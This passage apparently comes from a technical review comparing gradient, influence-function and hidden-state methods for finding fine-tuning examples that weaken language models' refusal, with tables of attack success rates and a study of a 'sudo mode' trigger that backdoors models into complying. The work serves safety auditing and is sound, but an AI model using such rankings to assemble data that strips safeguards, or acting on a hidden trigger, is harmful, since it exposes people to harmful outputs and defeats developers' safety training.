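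A 412-million-parameter model pretrained on the selected data averaged 0.235 across 22 tasks, compared with 0.214 for random data and 0.227 for data selected without the term for overlap. Selection took 12% of the total compute. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, it took 7%, and the advantage over random data was smaller (0.307 against 0.295). The learned predictor was good at finding redundancy but poor at finding strong complementarity. This is a serious gap for refusal, because examples are complementary just before they cross a threshold.

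Yu and colleagues also found that selecting by individual influence and selecting by group influence produce different sets after about a hundred examples. Many of the selected sets in the refusal experiments are that size.

### Rescoring after each removal

Another remedy is to remove the top-ranked example, retrain, score the remaining examples again and repeat. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, explain why scoring only once can fail. In linear regression, suppose that there are c copies of an example with leverage h, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly one copy pulls the fitted line towards itself. Removing all the copies changes a prediction by

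c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times as much as removing one. With two copies and a leverage of 0.45, the ratio is 11. One copy alone looks unimportant because the other holds the line in place, so a single round of scoring ranks both too low. The formula of Heo and colleagues wouldn't correct this, because it still adds up the shifts in the weights.

Hu and colleagues compared one-time scoring with rescoring on a regression task, a simple classifier and a small neural network for handwritten digits. Rescoring found sets with greater influence in every case. It still fails on clusters of copies because the first choice depends on the same misleading scores and the method never reverses a choice. In the 20-example case with k = 10, leave-one-out effects would stay at zero until only ten examples remained, so rescoring would have no basis for choosing which to remove before then.

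Greedy removal, which takes out one example at a time, may be good enough for filtering data but not for assigning blame to individual examples. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) computes exactly which set has the largest effect when removed, for a class of simple regressions. Across several datasets, greedy removal usually had nearly as large an effect but often selected different examples.

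Scores can also go out of date as a model trains. In *MATES* (2024), which scores pretraining texts individually, a text about forklift training ranked 5,954th among 80,000 at one checkpoint and first at a later one. For a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, the compute is manageable if the developer removes examples in batches. At 30 minutes per run, removing 2,000 examples one at a time would take 1,000 GPU-hours, while removing them in ten batches of 200 would take five GPU-hours, plus the time for scoring.

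### What a filter leaves behind

A filter that ranks examples correctly can still fail to restore refusal. If a dataset contains 200 interchangeable examples and ten are enough to make refusal collapse, the filter has to remove 191 of them. Removing the top 100 would change nothing, and the developer might wrongly conclude that those examples were harmless. SafeTulu, the filtered version of Tulu 3, lowered ASR without eliminating the damage. Remaining substitutes could be one reason, and ranking errors could be another.

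The tests of SQSD don't rule out this possibility. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 high-scoring examples and got a high ASR, so those examples are enough to cause damage. They didn't retrain on the full dataset without those examples, so the tests don't show whether the damage depends on them.

Deleting every refusal demonstration with a leave-one-out effect of zero could remove all the demonstrations that cover one kind of request.

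A developer can look for both problems by retraining after removing, say, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the data, and comparing each model with one retrained after removing the same amount at random. If there is a threshold, the refusal rate may stay flat and then jump. The log-probability of refusal may start to rise earlier, which would show that the filter is removing the right examples but hasn't yet removed enough.

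## How do comparisons of hidden states rank the same examples?

A gradient score needs a forward pass through the model to calculate the loss and a backward pass to find how the loss depends on the weights. Comparing hidden states needs only the forward pass, which saves time and memory, but the comparison doesn't account for how training on an example would change the weights.

### The basic comparison

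In the simplest version, an auditor runs each fine-tuning example through the model and records the hidden state at the last token, a list of a few thousand numbers. The auditor does the same for m harmful anchors, each a harmful prompt with a harmful answer. The score of an example z is its average cosine similarity to the anchors,

(1/m) Σ cos(h(z), h(a)),

and the highest scores mark the riskiest examples. He and colleagues tested this alongside their gradient score, with 100 anchors according to Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*.

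The method assumes that examples with similar hidden states have similar effects in training. A little algebra shows where this can fail. In-Run Data Shapley computes the dot product of two gradients from each layer's inputs h and error signals e, which record how the layer's output should change. For one token in one layer, the dot product is

(h(z) · h(a)) × (e(z) · e(a)).

Comparing hidden states keeps the first factor, their similarity, and drops the second, the product of the error signals. Suppose two examples share a harmful prompt, but one response begins with a refusal word and the other with a compliance word. At the output layer, just before the first word, their hidden states are identical, so the cosine similarity is 1. If those two words were the only options and the model gave the refusal word a probability of p, the product of the error signals would be −2p(1 − p). This is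 negative, so learning one response makes the other less likely. By the last token, the hidden states reflect the responses as well as the shared prompt. The shared prompt may be why representation similarity did so badly with refusal demonstrations in the experiments of Jiao and colleagues.

The second factor, the error signal, also depends on how much the model has left to learn. If the model already gives a response with near certainty, the error signal is close to zero and training on that response changes almost nothing, but the hidden state does not reflect this. The score therefore measures resemblance rather than causal effect, and only retraining can show whether it predicts an effect on refusal.

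### Finding the layer that controls refusal

The hidden states of different layers can rank the same examples differently. LARF, the method in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, looks for the layer with the most influence on refusal. It multiplies all the weights in one layer by 1.1 and counts how many of a set of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model refuses. It then repeats the count with factors of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8. The "safety-sensitive" layer is the one where the number of refusals changes most relative to the change in the weights. This was layer 13 in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B.

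LARF averages the hidden states of its harmful anchors at that layer, does the same for refusals of the same prompts, and gives each example the score

cos(h(z), harmful average) − cos(h(z), safe average).

As with gradients, the ranking depends on the safe anchors. Without them, the examples that LARF ranked riskiest did less damage to Llama-3, and the ones it ranked safest did much more. The researchers also tested the choice of layer 13 by fine-tuning Llama-3 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples ranked riskiest using each layer from 11 to 31. Layer 13's selection produced the highest ASR on all three sets of harmful prompts.

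Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked riskiest gave an ASR of 39.0% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Random examples gave 18.5%, and the riskiest by He and colleagues' two-anchor gradient score gave 12.5%. LARF's safest 1,000 gave 0%. LARF didn't always beat gradient methods, though. For Llama-3-8B, the two methods were almost level on Alpaca, at 35.5% and 35.0%. On Dolly, the examples chosen for that model by GradSafe, a gradient method that ignores the responses, were more damaging than LARF's on two of the three tests, although the paper describes LARF as the most effective method for all models.

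The gains were smaller when the researchers used LARF as a filter. They took 10,000 examples each of programming, medical and maths data, removed the 2,000 that LARF ranked riskiest, and compared the result with random removal. Across three models and three datasets, ASR was lower with LARF in eight of the nine cases and the same in the ninth. The average drop was 2.7 points and the largest was 6. In five cases the difference was at most three answers out of 400. Scores on the tasks themselves stayed within 0.7 points. Evidently, a ranking can pick out extreme examples from a general collection and still lower ASR only slightly when used to filter a specialised dataset, perhaps because such data contains fewer extremes.

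### Measuring a shift towards compliance

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two anchor averages with a single direction. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's hidden states still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they had moved towards compliance. This resembles Guo and colleagues' finding about the surviving refusal signal. Zhang and colleagues therefore try to measure how far each example pushes the model towards compliance.

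They take 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and average the hidden states over the tokens of each response. The compliance direction v is the average for the harmful answers minus the average for the refusals. They then pick the layer where the largest share of the variation along v lies between the two kinds of response rather than within them. This gave layers 14, 14 and 19 for the same three models. LARF uses the states output by layers 13, 13 and 18, so the two methods may use the same states but number them differently.

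The score of an example with target response y′ is

(h(y′) − h(y)) · v,

where v now has length 1 and y is the response the original model would write. Subtracting h(y) brings back some of what the basic comparison lacks. If the target is exactly what the model would have written anyway, the score is zero.

Generating a response to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so in practice Zhang and colleagues replace h(y) with the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. With this change, a response identical to the model's own no longer scores zero. To justify the shortcut, they compared average scores for groups of compliant and refusing responses with compliance ratings from GPT-4, and found correlations above 0.9 for all three models. These correlations confirm that the score separates acceptance from refusal, but they are weak evidence that it can rank thousands of Alpaca examples that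 all comply.

Zhang and colleagues tested DataShield by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on examples from Alpaca and Dolly, then measuring ASR on three sets of harmful prompts. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples that DataShield ranked riskiest gave the highest ASR of any method in 16 of the 18 comparisons. In the test most relevant to a developer, they drew 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed the 20% ranked riskiest and fine-tuned on the rest. The table shows the ASRs for Llama-3.1-8B. DirectHarm4 and HEx-PHI are two further collections of harmful requests.

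| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca: DirectHarm4 (%) | Alpaca: HarmBench (%) | Alpaca: HEx-PHI (%) | Dolly: DirectHarm4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.00 | 9.50 | 7.93 | 11.00 |
| Unfiltered | 61.75 | 47.50 | 34.48 | 80.50 |
| Two-anchor gradient filter | 52.00 | 34.00 | 27.93 | 71.50 |
| SEAL filter | 42.50 | 21.50 | 16.55 | 53.75 |
| LARF filter | 39.50 | 18.00 | 14.14 | 50.25 |
| DataShield filter | 32.50 | 14.50 | 10.34 | 47.00 |

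The reduction from 61.75% to 32.50% is large. The comparison has no baseline for removing 20% at random, but in *Follow the Gradient*, removing a random 20% changed ASR by at most 4.3 points. The seven-point lead over LARF is less certain. DirectHarm4 has 400 prompts, so the gap is about twice its standard error from the choice of prompts alone, which excludes variation between seeds. On DirectHarm4, the filtered models are also still three to four times as likely as the original model to give harmful answers.

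Some of the other results need more caution because they contain repeated figures. SEAL's ASRs for its riskiest 1,000 and safest 1,000 examples are identical in 16 of 18 places. The figures for the safest examples also match, in all 18 places, those the LARF paper gives for SEAL's riskiest. These figures therefore aren't evidence of how well SEAL separates risky examples from safe ones. In the Dolly filtering experiment, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 have the same three ASRs after GradSafe filtering, and Qwen2.5's unfiltered results match Llama-3's after gradient filtering. The random baseline also looks doubtful, since its HEx-PHI result is the same for Alpaca and Dolly in each of the three models. The Llama-3.1 filtering results in the table don't contain these repetitions, so they are safer to rely on.

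Surprisingly, fine-tuning Llama-3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that DataShield ranked safest lowered ASR on DirectHarm4 from 11.0% to 0.75%, so together these examples had a positive safety value. Some of them may have been refusals, since a score based on compliance would rank any refusals left in Alpaca as safest. The model might also have become more cautious about everything, but the experiment didn't measure over-refusal.

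Ranking took half an hour for 10,000 examples on one GPU, compared with 3.5 hours for the two-anchor gradients and ten minutes for LARF.

### Long answers and short ones

Both methods rank a certain kind of example as riskier. LARF's riskiest 1,000 Alpaca examples had responses averaging 333 to 354 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 138 for the whole dataset. Between 516 and 872 of them answered point by point, compared with 276 in a typical thousand. On Dolly, DataShield ranked brainstorming and open questions near the top for risk, including a personal reflection on the joys and miseries of parenting. It ranked classification and information extraction near the bottom. A statement that cats do not have wings was among its safest examples.

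This is almost the opposite of what Bach and colleagues found with gradient length, where short-answer tasks such as classification looked risky. The test by Wang and colleagues supports the hidden-state methods, since Dolly's shortest responses did hardly any damage. But if long, open-ended answers are the main cause of damage, sorting by response length would find many of the same examples without any model. Comparing LARF and DataShield with that ranking would show whether they detect anything beyond format.

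### Rankings from several models

Hidden states are specific to a model, so a ranking made with one model may not suit another. In a separate paper that shares the short title *DataShield*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) scored Alpaca and Dolly with four models and compared the results. The average rank correlation between two models was only 0.08 on Alpaca and 0.22 on Dolly. The models agreed more about the riskiest fifth of each dataset. On average, two models' selections shared about two thirds of their examples on Alpaca and three fifths on Dolly, compared with the one fifth expected by chance.

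Wu and colleagues respond by averaging scores from Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model they find the three most safety-sensitive layers with LARF's procedure and join their hidden states into one long list. They then change how an example is compared with its anchors. Suppose harmful answers come in two kinds, with hidden states pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average points halfway between, so an example that matches the first kind exactly has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to it. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues keep the 16 main directions among the harmful anchors and another 16 among the refusals. The score is

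‖P(unsafe) h‖² / ‖h‖² − ‖P(safe) h‖² / ‖h‖²,

where P projects the hidden state onto the space spanned by each set of directions. Each term is the share of the state's squared length that lies in that space, which would be 1 for the example just described.

They removed the riskiest 20% of Alpaca or Dolly and fine-tuned four models that were not used in the scoring, from Qwen3-4B to Gemma-2-27B. The table averages the ASRs over both datasets, all four models and two sets of harmful prompts. SOT reweights the data to resemble a safe reference set.

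| Examples removed | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 48.0 |
| Random 20% | 42.4 |
| SEAL | 29.7 |
| Two-anchor gradients | 29.6 |
| LARF | 24.9 |
| SOT | 23.7 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 15.1 |

The new method has a clear advantage of 8.6 percentage points over SOT, the strongest competitor. The paper's headline reduction of 14.6% over the best existing filters is the gap to SEAL, also in percentage points. The method kept a smaller advantage when its competitors could use the target model. On Dolly, using the target's hidden states lowered LARF's average ASR from 26.0% to 21.9%, compared with 14.2% for the new method, which did not use the target.

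Most of the benefit seems to come from using several directions. On Dolly with Qwen3-4B, Wu and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI of 19.3% when they compared examples with simple averages and 7.6% when they used the 16 directions. With only the unsafe directions, the ASR was 37.8%, higher than the 34.6% they got without removing any examples. The same happened with Gemma-3-12B.

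Wu and colleagues also score parts of a response. They split it at punctuation and spaces, then exclude the riskiest 20% of segments from the loss but keep them in the text. A hidden state carries information from everything before it, so one alarming phrase would make all later segments look risky. To avoid this, they score each segment by the largest jump in risk within it. Average ASR was 14.9%, about the same as after removing whole examples, compared with 47.1% when random segments were masked. An auditor could use this method to find the part of a long answer that matters for safety, though the experiment measured only the combined effect of all the masked segments.

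### Resemblance to earlier safety training

One reason models disagree may be that they learned to refuse from different data. Hsiung and colleagues tested whether the similarity between safety data and later fine-tuning data affects how well refusal survives. They safety-trained Llama-2's base model on harmful prompts with responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat, choosing these examples by the cosine similarity of their hidden states to those of the later fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat summaries. The table, from an expanded version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, shows the share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning for the 7B and 13B models with 5,000 safety examples.

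| Safety examples | 7B, Alpaca (%) | 7B, SAMSum (%) | 13B, Alpaca (%) | 13B, SAMSum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to fine-tuning data | 44.7 | 39.0 | 52.8 | 80.3 |
| Random | 41.3 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 76.3 |
| Least similar | 39.7 | 35.7 | 48.7 | 70.0 |

The least similar safety data did better than the most similar in 15 of 16 comparisons, counting further tests with 1,000 safety examples and with two more damaging fine-tuning sets. The exception was the 7B model with 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuned on openly harmful data. Most of the differences are small enough that each could be chance, but their direction is consistent. The largest difference in the table, 10.3 points, partly existed before fine-tuning, because the 13B models with similar safety data already gave more unsafe answers than those with dissimilar data (16.7% against 10.3%, averaged over the four fine-tuning sets).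 Using all 7,774 safety examples helped the 7B model more than choosing among them did, and lowered the rate on Alpaca to 32.3%.

If this result holds, the safety value of a fine-tuning example depends partly on data that the developer of the fine-tuned model may never see. That would be a reason not to reuse one model's ranking for a model with different safety training.

Hsiung and colleagues also question whether harmless data does damage because it resembles harmful answers. They grouped Alpaca into 20 clusters by hidden state, without any anchors, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of list-style questions. The share of unsafe answers was 56.3%, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning on the 100 examples most similar to harmful anchors. On Dolly, the shares were 68.7% for a cluster and 52.3% for the examples chosen with anchors. They suggest that the model overfits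 to a uniform set of examples and loses its earlier training. But work by He and colleagues had already given reason to suspect lists, so fine-tuning on equally uniform clusters in other formats would better test whether uniformity or the list format does the damage.

### Adding the error signal back

RepT, from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, restores some of the information that the basic comparison drops. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden state instead of the weights. This gradient has a few thousand entries rather than billions, and it describes how the hidden state would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT joins the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, h, to the gradient at the first token of the response, g, and compares the joined lists by cosine similarity. Leaving aside the division by length, the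 score is

h(z) · h(a) + g(z) · g(a).

Comparing two examples by their weight gradients at a layer multiplies the similarity of their hidden states by the similarity of their hidden-state gradients, whereas RepT adds the two similarities. RepT could therefore give a high score to a refusal demonstration and a harmful answer to the same prompt, if the hidden states are so much larger than the gradients that their similarity outweighs the disagreement between the gradients.

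Li and colleagues choose a layer by comparing the hidden states of neighbouring layers and taking the point where they differ most, or the last layer if no point stands out. They mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones from Alpaca and fine-tuned three models on the mixture, which then gave harmful answers to at least 99% of harmful test prompts. For each harmful test answer, they ranked the training examples and counted how many of the top 250 were harmful. The share was between 97% and 99% for RepT and between 24% and 29% for LESS, the best gradient score in most of these tests. A random ranking would average 5%.

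These results are almost perfect, but the task was easy for a method based on resemblance because the planted examples and the test prompts came from the same collection, and the rest of the data was ordinary instructions. A mixture that included refusal demonstrations would test whether the gradient half of the score helps separate harmful examples from refusals. Li and colleagues also measured only recovery of the planted examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing the flagged examples restores refusal. The figures for LESS are uncertain because the share of harmful examples in its top 100 for Llama-2-7B is 42.5% in the main results and 85.1% in a comparison of running times.

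RepT saves the most time over LESS when a developer trains all the weights. For Llama-2-7B, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140 hours. With LoRA, which requires gradients for far fewer weights, RepT took 0.37 hours and LESS took 0.56 hours.

### Choosing refusal demonstrations

Hidden states can also help to select the examples that strengthen refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a reasoning model's hidden state whether the model is about to refuse. They applied it to every token of the thinking that the model writes out before it answers. In models with poor safety, the predicted probability of refusal rose as the model processed a harmful request and stayed high, then collapsed over the last few tokens before the answer. The models had apparently detected the harm and then lost their tendency to refuse.

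The paper's selection method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, scores each prompt in a safety dataset by the size of this collapse, the steady probability minus the final one. It keeps the prompts with the largest drops, on the theory that the model's behavior on these needs the most repair. The introduction says that training on the top 1.3% of the data brought ASR below 5%. The detailed results are for 700 of 40,000 examples, or about 1.8%, and show slightly higher ASRs.

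| Safety training data | 8B model: JailbreakBench / WildJailbreak (%) | 7B model: JailbreakBench / WildJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 / 19.0 | 31.2 / 38.0 |
| 700 chosen by Cliff-as-a-Judge | 5.0 / 6.0 | 3.0 / 6.0 |
| About 5,600 chosen by a moderation model | 4.0 / 6.5 | 1.5 / 1.8 |
| All 40,000 | 2.5 / 2.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |

Both models are versions of DeepSeek-R1, and the two tests use direct and disguised harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples produced most of the full dataset's improvement, with a slightly smaller loss of accuracy on reasoning questions. But the comparison doesn't include 700 random examples. Refusal demonstrations have steeply diminishing returns, as the experiment by Qi and colleagues showed, so a random 700 might have done nearly as well.

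The size of the collapse also depends only on the prompt and on the model's own thinking. Two demonstrations with the same prompt would get the same score even if one response was a clear refusal and the other a vague warning, although training on them could have quite different effects.

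## Do the costlier methods rank examples better than hidden-state similarity?

Most of the comparisons described so far come from papers that propose one of the methods being compared. In the LARF and DataShield papers, the new hidden-state scores usually beat gradient scores. In the SafeTulu paper, the new gradient score beat a judge model and an earlier gradient score. Researchers who weren't proposing a method have also compared hidden-state similarity with costlier methods. The costlier methods they tested were gradient scores and influence functions, which estimate the effect of retraining without doing any, so the results don't show how well Shapley values or datamodels would do.

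### Finding 20 harmful examples among 250

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mixed 20 harmful examples with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones from Alpaca. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on these mixtures with LoRA. Even with 230 harmless examples, both models gave harmful answers to about 90% of harmful test prompts, compared with less than 1% after training on harmless examples alone.

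For each harmful test answer, the researchers ranked the training examples in four ways. Representation similarity compared final-layer hidden states at the last token. The other three used gradients, one directly and two (LiSSA and DataInf) to approximate influence functions. Accuracy in the table is how often the top-ranked example was harmful, and coverage is the share of the 20 harmful examples in the top 20. Both are for the mixture with 230 harmless examples.

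| Method | Llama-2: accuracy (%) | Llama-2: coverage (%) | Mistral: accuracy (%) | Mistral: coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 97.7 | 51.3 | 96.0 | 16.1 |
| DataInf | 7.3 | 13.6 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| LiSSA | 0.3 | 14.3 | 21.2 | 10.8 |
| Plain gradients | 0.1 | 13.4 | 21.2 | 10.7 |
| Random order | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Representation similarity was far more accurate, but high accuracy is easy for it to achieve. The top-ranked example only has to resemble the test answer, and all the harmful prompts came from one collection, with answers written by one small model. Coverage is more relevant to filtering. On Mistral, the top 20 contained about three harmful examples on average, so deleting those 20 would have left about 17 harmful examples in the data.

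The study also includes a test with refusals in the training data. The models learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, such as "sudo mode", and to refuse the rest. Representation similarity recovered between 89% and 100% of the examples with the right trigger, compared with 18% to 79% for the gradient methods. So refusals in the data don't always make hidden-state similarity unreliable. But in this test the trigger was part of the prompt, and the compliant answers often opened with a phrase specific to it, so similarity was a good way to find the matching examples.

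Li and colleagues offer three reasons for the failure of influence functions. The first concerns the Hessian H. To invert it, the approximations add a damping constant λ to its diagonal. For a LoRA model, the researchers argue, H is close to zero in most directions, so

(H + λI)⁻¹ ≈ I/λ,

and the correction does little except rescale the score. This would explain why LiSSA and plain gradients gave almost the same results. The second reason is that gradients become unreliable late in training. The models in this experiment made up to 50 passes through the mixture, by which point they had probably learned most examples so well that little gradient was left to compare.

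The third reason is less convincing. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its weights by the same distance, 0.13, but the attack success rate rose by 0.2 points with the harmless data and 90.7 points with the harmful data. The researchers conclude that changes in the weights don't reliably reflect changes in behaviour. But gradient scores measure direction, and two weight changes of the same size can point in different directions.

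### Ten thousand conversations, with and without refusals

DATE-LM, the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues described earlier, is a larger test. It mixes between 66 and 97 harmful examples from one of three collections into 10,000 ordinary conversations. The table shows the AUPRC averaged over the three collections, first without and then with refusal demonstrations in the data.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
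|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.672 / 0.498 | 0.759 / 0.597 | 0.989 / 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.704 / 0.515 | 0.695 / 0.481 | 0.627 / 0.372 |
| EKFAC | 0.571 / 0.313 | 0.609 / 0.334 | – |

The moderation classifier WildGuard scored about 0.82 in both cases, so representation similarity beat it only on the largest model and only without refusals. Representation similarity also had a large lead over LESS only on that model, and on Pythia-1B LESS was slightly ahead.

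EKFAC, an influence-function method, takes more compute than LESS but did worse on both models that were small enough to test it on. Jiao and colleagues found that scores based on cosine similarity consistently beat those based on dot products, and EKFAC uses a dot product. Dividing out gradient length seems to have helped more than correcting for curvature.

One of the refusal demonstrations shows why hidden-state similarity fails. The prompt asks how to treat women as they were treated under Taliban rule. The response declines, then calls the Taliban's treatment of women oppressive and inhumane. The prompt and response share a subject and fluent prose with a harmful answer, so their hidden states are probably close to those of the harmful anchors. WildGuard was trained to judge whether a response is harmful, so a shared subject affects its output less.

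LESS averages over the whole response, which gives little weight to the first few words, where the error signals in gradients should in principle separate a refusal from a harmful answer. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports that the format of an answer affects gradient similarity more than the content of the task does, so gradient similarity also reflects a kind of surface resemblance.

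The benchmark may be unfair to both approaches because it uses only harmful anchors. A refusal should resemble safe anchors at least as much as harmful ones. Subtracting similarity to safe anchors, as LARF and the method from He and colleagues do, might therefore remove much of the confusion.

Some of the differences also come from unstable scores. On Llama-3.1-8B with the XSTest-Response collection, adding refusal demonstrations raised LESS's AUPRC from 0.615 to 0.744. Adding negative examples to a fixed ranking can't raise its AUPRC, so the scores of the original examples must have changed, presumably because the researchers had fine-tuned the model on a different mixture.

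### LESS did better after retraining

As discussed earlier, chance could explain the gaps between LESS and representation similarity on Llama-3.1-8B in the retraining test by Jiao and colleagues. The results for the two smaller models make that explanation less likely. The table shows ASR averaged over the three collections, and its last row is for models trained without any of the harmful examples.

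| Training data | Pythia-1B (%) | Llama-3.2-1B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 40.7 | 46.0 | 62.2 |
| 30 removed by WildGuard | 45.1 | 44.2 | 57.3 |
| 30 removed by representation similarity | 38.0 | 42.2 | 61.1 |
| 30 removed by LESS | 35.1 | 37.1 | 50.0 |
| No harmful examples | 33.3 | 36.9 | 50.0 |

LESS had the lowest ASR of the four filters tested in all nine comparisons, which covered three models and three collections. If the filters were equally good and the errors independent, the chance of the same filter winning all nine would be 1 in 65,536. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could still explain a single gap.

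The sizes of the effects are much less certain. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 10 to 30 prompts, each answered five times. On ToxicChat, the 8B model had an ASR of 32.0% when its training data contained no harmful examples. All four filters gave a lower ASR, even though each left at least 67 of the 97 harmful examples in place. Differences between training runs probably explain much of this gap. Pythia-1B also never had safety training, so its results are weak evidence about the loss of refusal.

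This retraining test used only the data without refusal demonstrations. When the data included them, LESS's AUPRC on the 8B model was 0.372, so its 30 top-ranked examples would probably have included refusals, and deleting those could have made the model less safe.

### Harmful content and harmful effect

The retraining results suggest that the method that best detects harmful text isn't necessarily the best for choosing which examples to remove. A hypothetical case shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a dataset of 10,100 examples contains 100 harmful ones, but only ten of them weaken refusal. One method ranks those ten first and scatters the other 90 at random. Its AUPRC is only about 0.11, even though removing its top ten examples would repair the model. Another method ranks all 100 harmful examples first, in random order, and gets a perfect AUPRC of 1. Removing its top 30 would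 delete, on average, only three of the ten that weaken refusal.

Planted-data tests also favour methods that rank examples by their resemblance to the anchors when the planted examples and the anchors come from the same collection, as in the tests of DABUF and RepT. When every example looks harmless, there are no content labels for a method to recover.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) separated the content of examples from their effect on the model by using only harmful examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 45% of test questions, most of them on other subjects. They then used various methods to choose a fifth of the data to remove, and retrained with 12 seeds for each version.

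Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the rate. Removing the fifth that EKFAC ranked most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful didn't change the rate significantly. In a follow-up with equal amounts of good and bad advice, WildGuard told the two apart with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EKFAC, but filtering by EKFAC was still at least as effective as filtering by WildGuard.

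This is the best evidence so far that detection results don't always match effects on the model, because results from 12 seeds are much less likely to be due to chance than those from the single runs common elsewhere. But the study measured emergent misalignment rather than refusal, and it didn't test hidden-state similarity. Plain gradient similarity also did nearly as well as EKFAC, so the extra compute for the Hessian improved results only slightly.

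*Concept Influence* does compare hidden states with influence functions by retraining, also on emergent misalignment, though its authors were promoting their own method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful, then filtered the data and retrained. Projecting hidden states onto a direction for "evil" worked about as well as influence functions in many settings, and their method, which combines the two, worked best.

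They also derive the projection from the influence function. For a direction v in one layer's hidden states, the influence of a training example, up to sign, is

vᵀ M ∇ℓ,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its hidden state, and M describes how a change to one input's hidden state carries over to another's. This already treats the Hessian as the identity matrix. Treating M as the identity too leaves v · ∇ℓ. The last step replaces ∇ℓ with the difference between the hidden states of the target response and of the model's own response, which gives the score that DataShield starts from. So a projection can be seen as a rough influence estimate, but the derivation gives no bound on the error from these replacements.

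### How much the rankings agree

If gradients and hidden states gave similar rankings, the choice between them would hardly matter. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested this in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* with 12 methods. Four used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate embedding models and three used word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random training examples for each combination of model and dataset.

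Rank correlations between gradient and hidden-state methods were low, so the researchers tried an easier test. They used one method's scores to predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods that used the same kind of information, and no pairing of a gradient method with a hidden-state method exceeded 65%, which corresponds to a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.3.

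The correlation could also be −0.3, because the test fits a separate predictor for each prompt, and a predictor can learn to reverse a score. This may explain why, within the gradient group, scores with a Hessian correction predicted plain gradient scores well even though the average rank correlation between them was negligible. The correction could be keeping the order for some prompts and reversing it for others. An auditor who substituted one score for the other to save compute wouldn't know whether the order had been kept or reversed for a given prompt.

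The paper reports in its abstract that agreement between different kinds of method depends on the task, but in its results section that the task largely doesn't affect it. In the statistical tests, the dataset and model had small but detectable effects on agreement. The researchers didn't remove examples and retrain, so the study shows that the rankings differ but not which is better.

They also found that gradient, hidden-state and embedding methods sometimes grouped refusals with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date, which are also stock replies but have nothing to do with safety. In DATE-LM, refusals were mistaken for harmful answers, probably because they shared a subject. Evidently, similarity in either form or subject can produce wrong matches, depending on what else is in the dataset.

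Gradient methods have found at least one training example that similarity missed. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an example used to train OLMo-3-7B that asks for a discriminatory monologue under the pretext of fiction. The response discusses safety and adds a disclaimer, then writes the monologue. Two gradient methods ranked this example first for many test prompts, while representation similarity didn't retrieve it. However, the researchers had searched specifically for such disagreements, and an example that ranks first for many prompts may just have an unusual gradient. Removing it and retraining would show whether it had any effect.

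### Why the studies disagree

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that many disagreements between methods arise because they estimate different quantities, even when each estimate is accurate. They tested this on a simple image classifier where they could calculate the effects exactly. Rankings of training examples by their effect on the loss and by their effect on the raw score of the correct class had a Kendall correlation of only 0.41. The effect of one training step and the effect of re-optimising the whole model, as influence functions estimate it, had a correlation of 0.04.

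The studies of harmful data differ in at least five such choices:

- **Anchors.** Jiao and colleagues normally used held-out harmful examples as anchors. When they used Pythia-1B's own harmful responses instead, LESS's AUPRC on one collection fell from 1.000 to 0.002, which is no better than chance.
- **Response tokens.** He and colleagues used the gradient of the first ten tokens, while *Follow the Gradient* used the whole document and treats this as an advantage.
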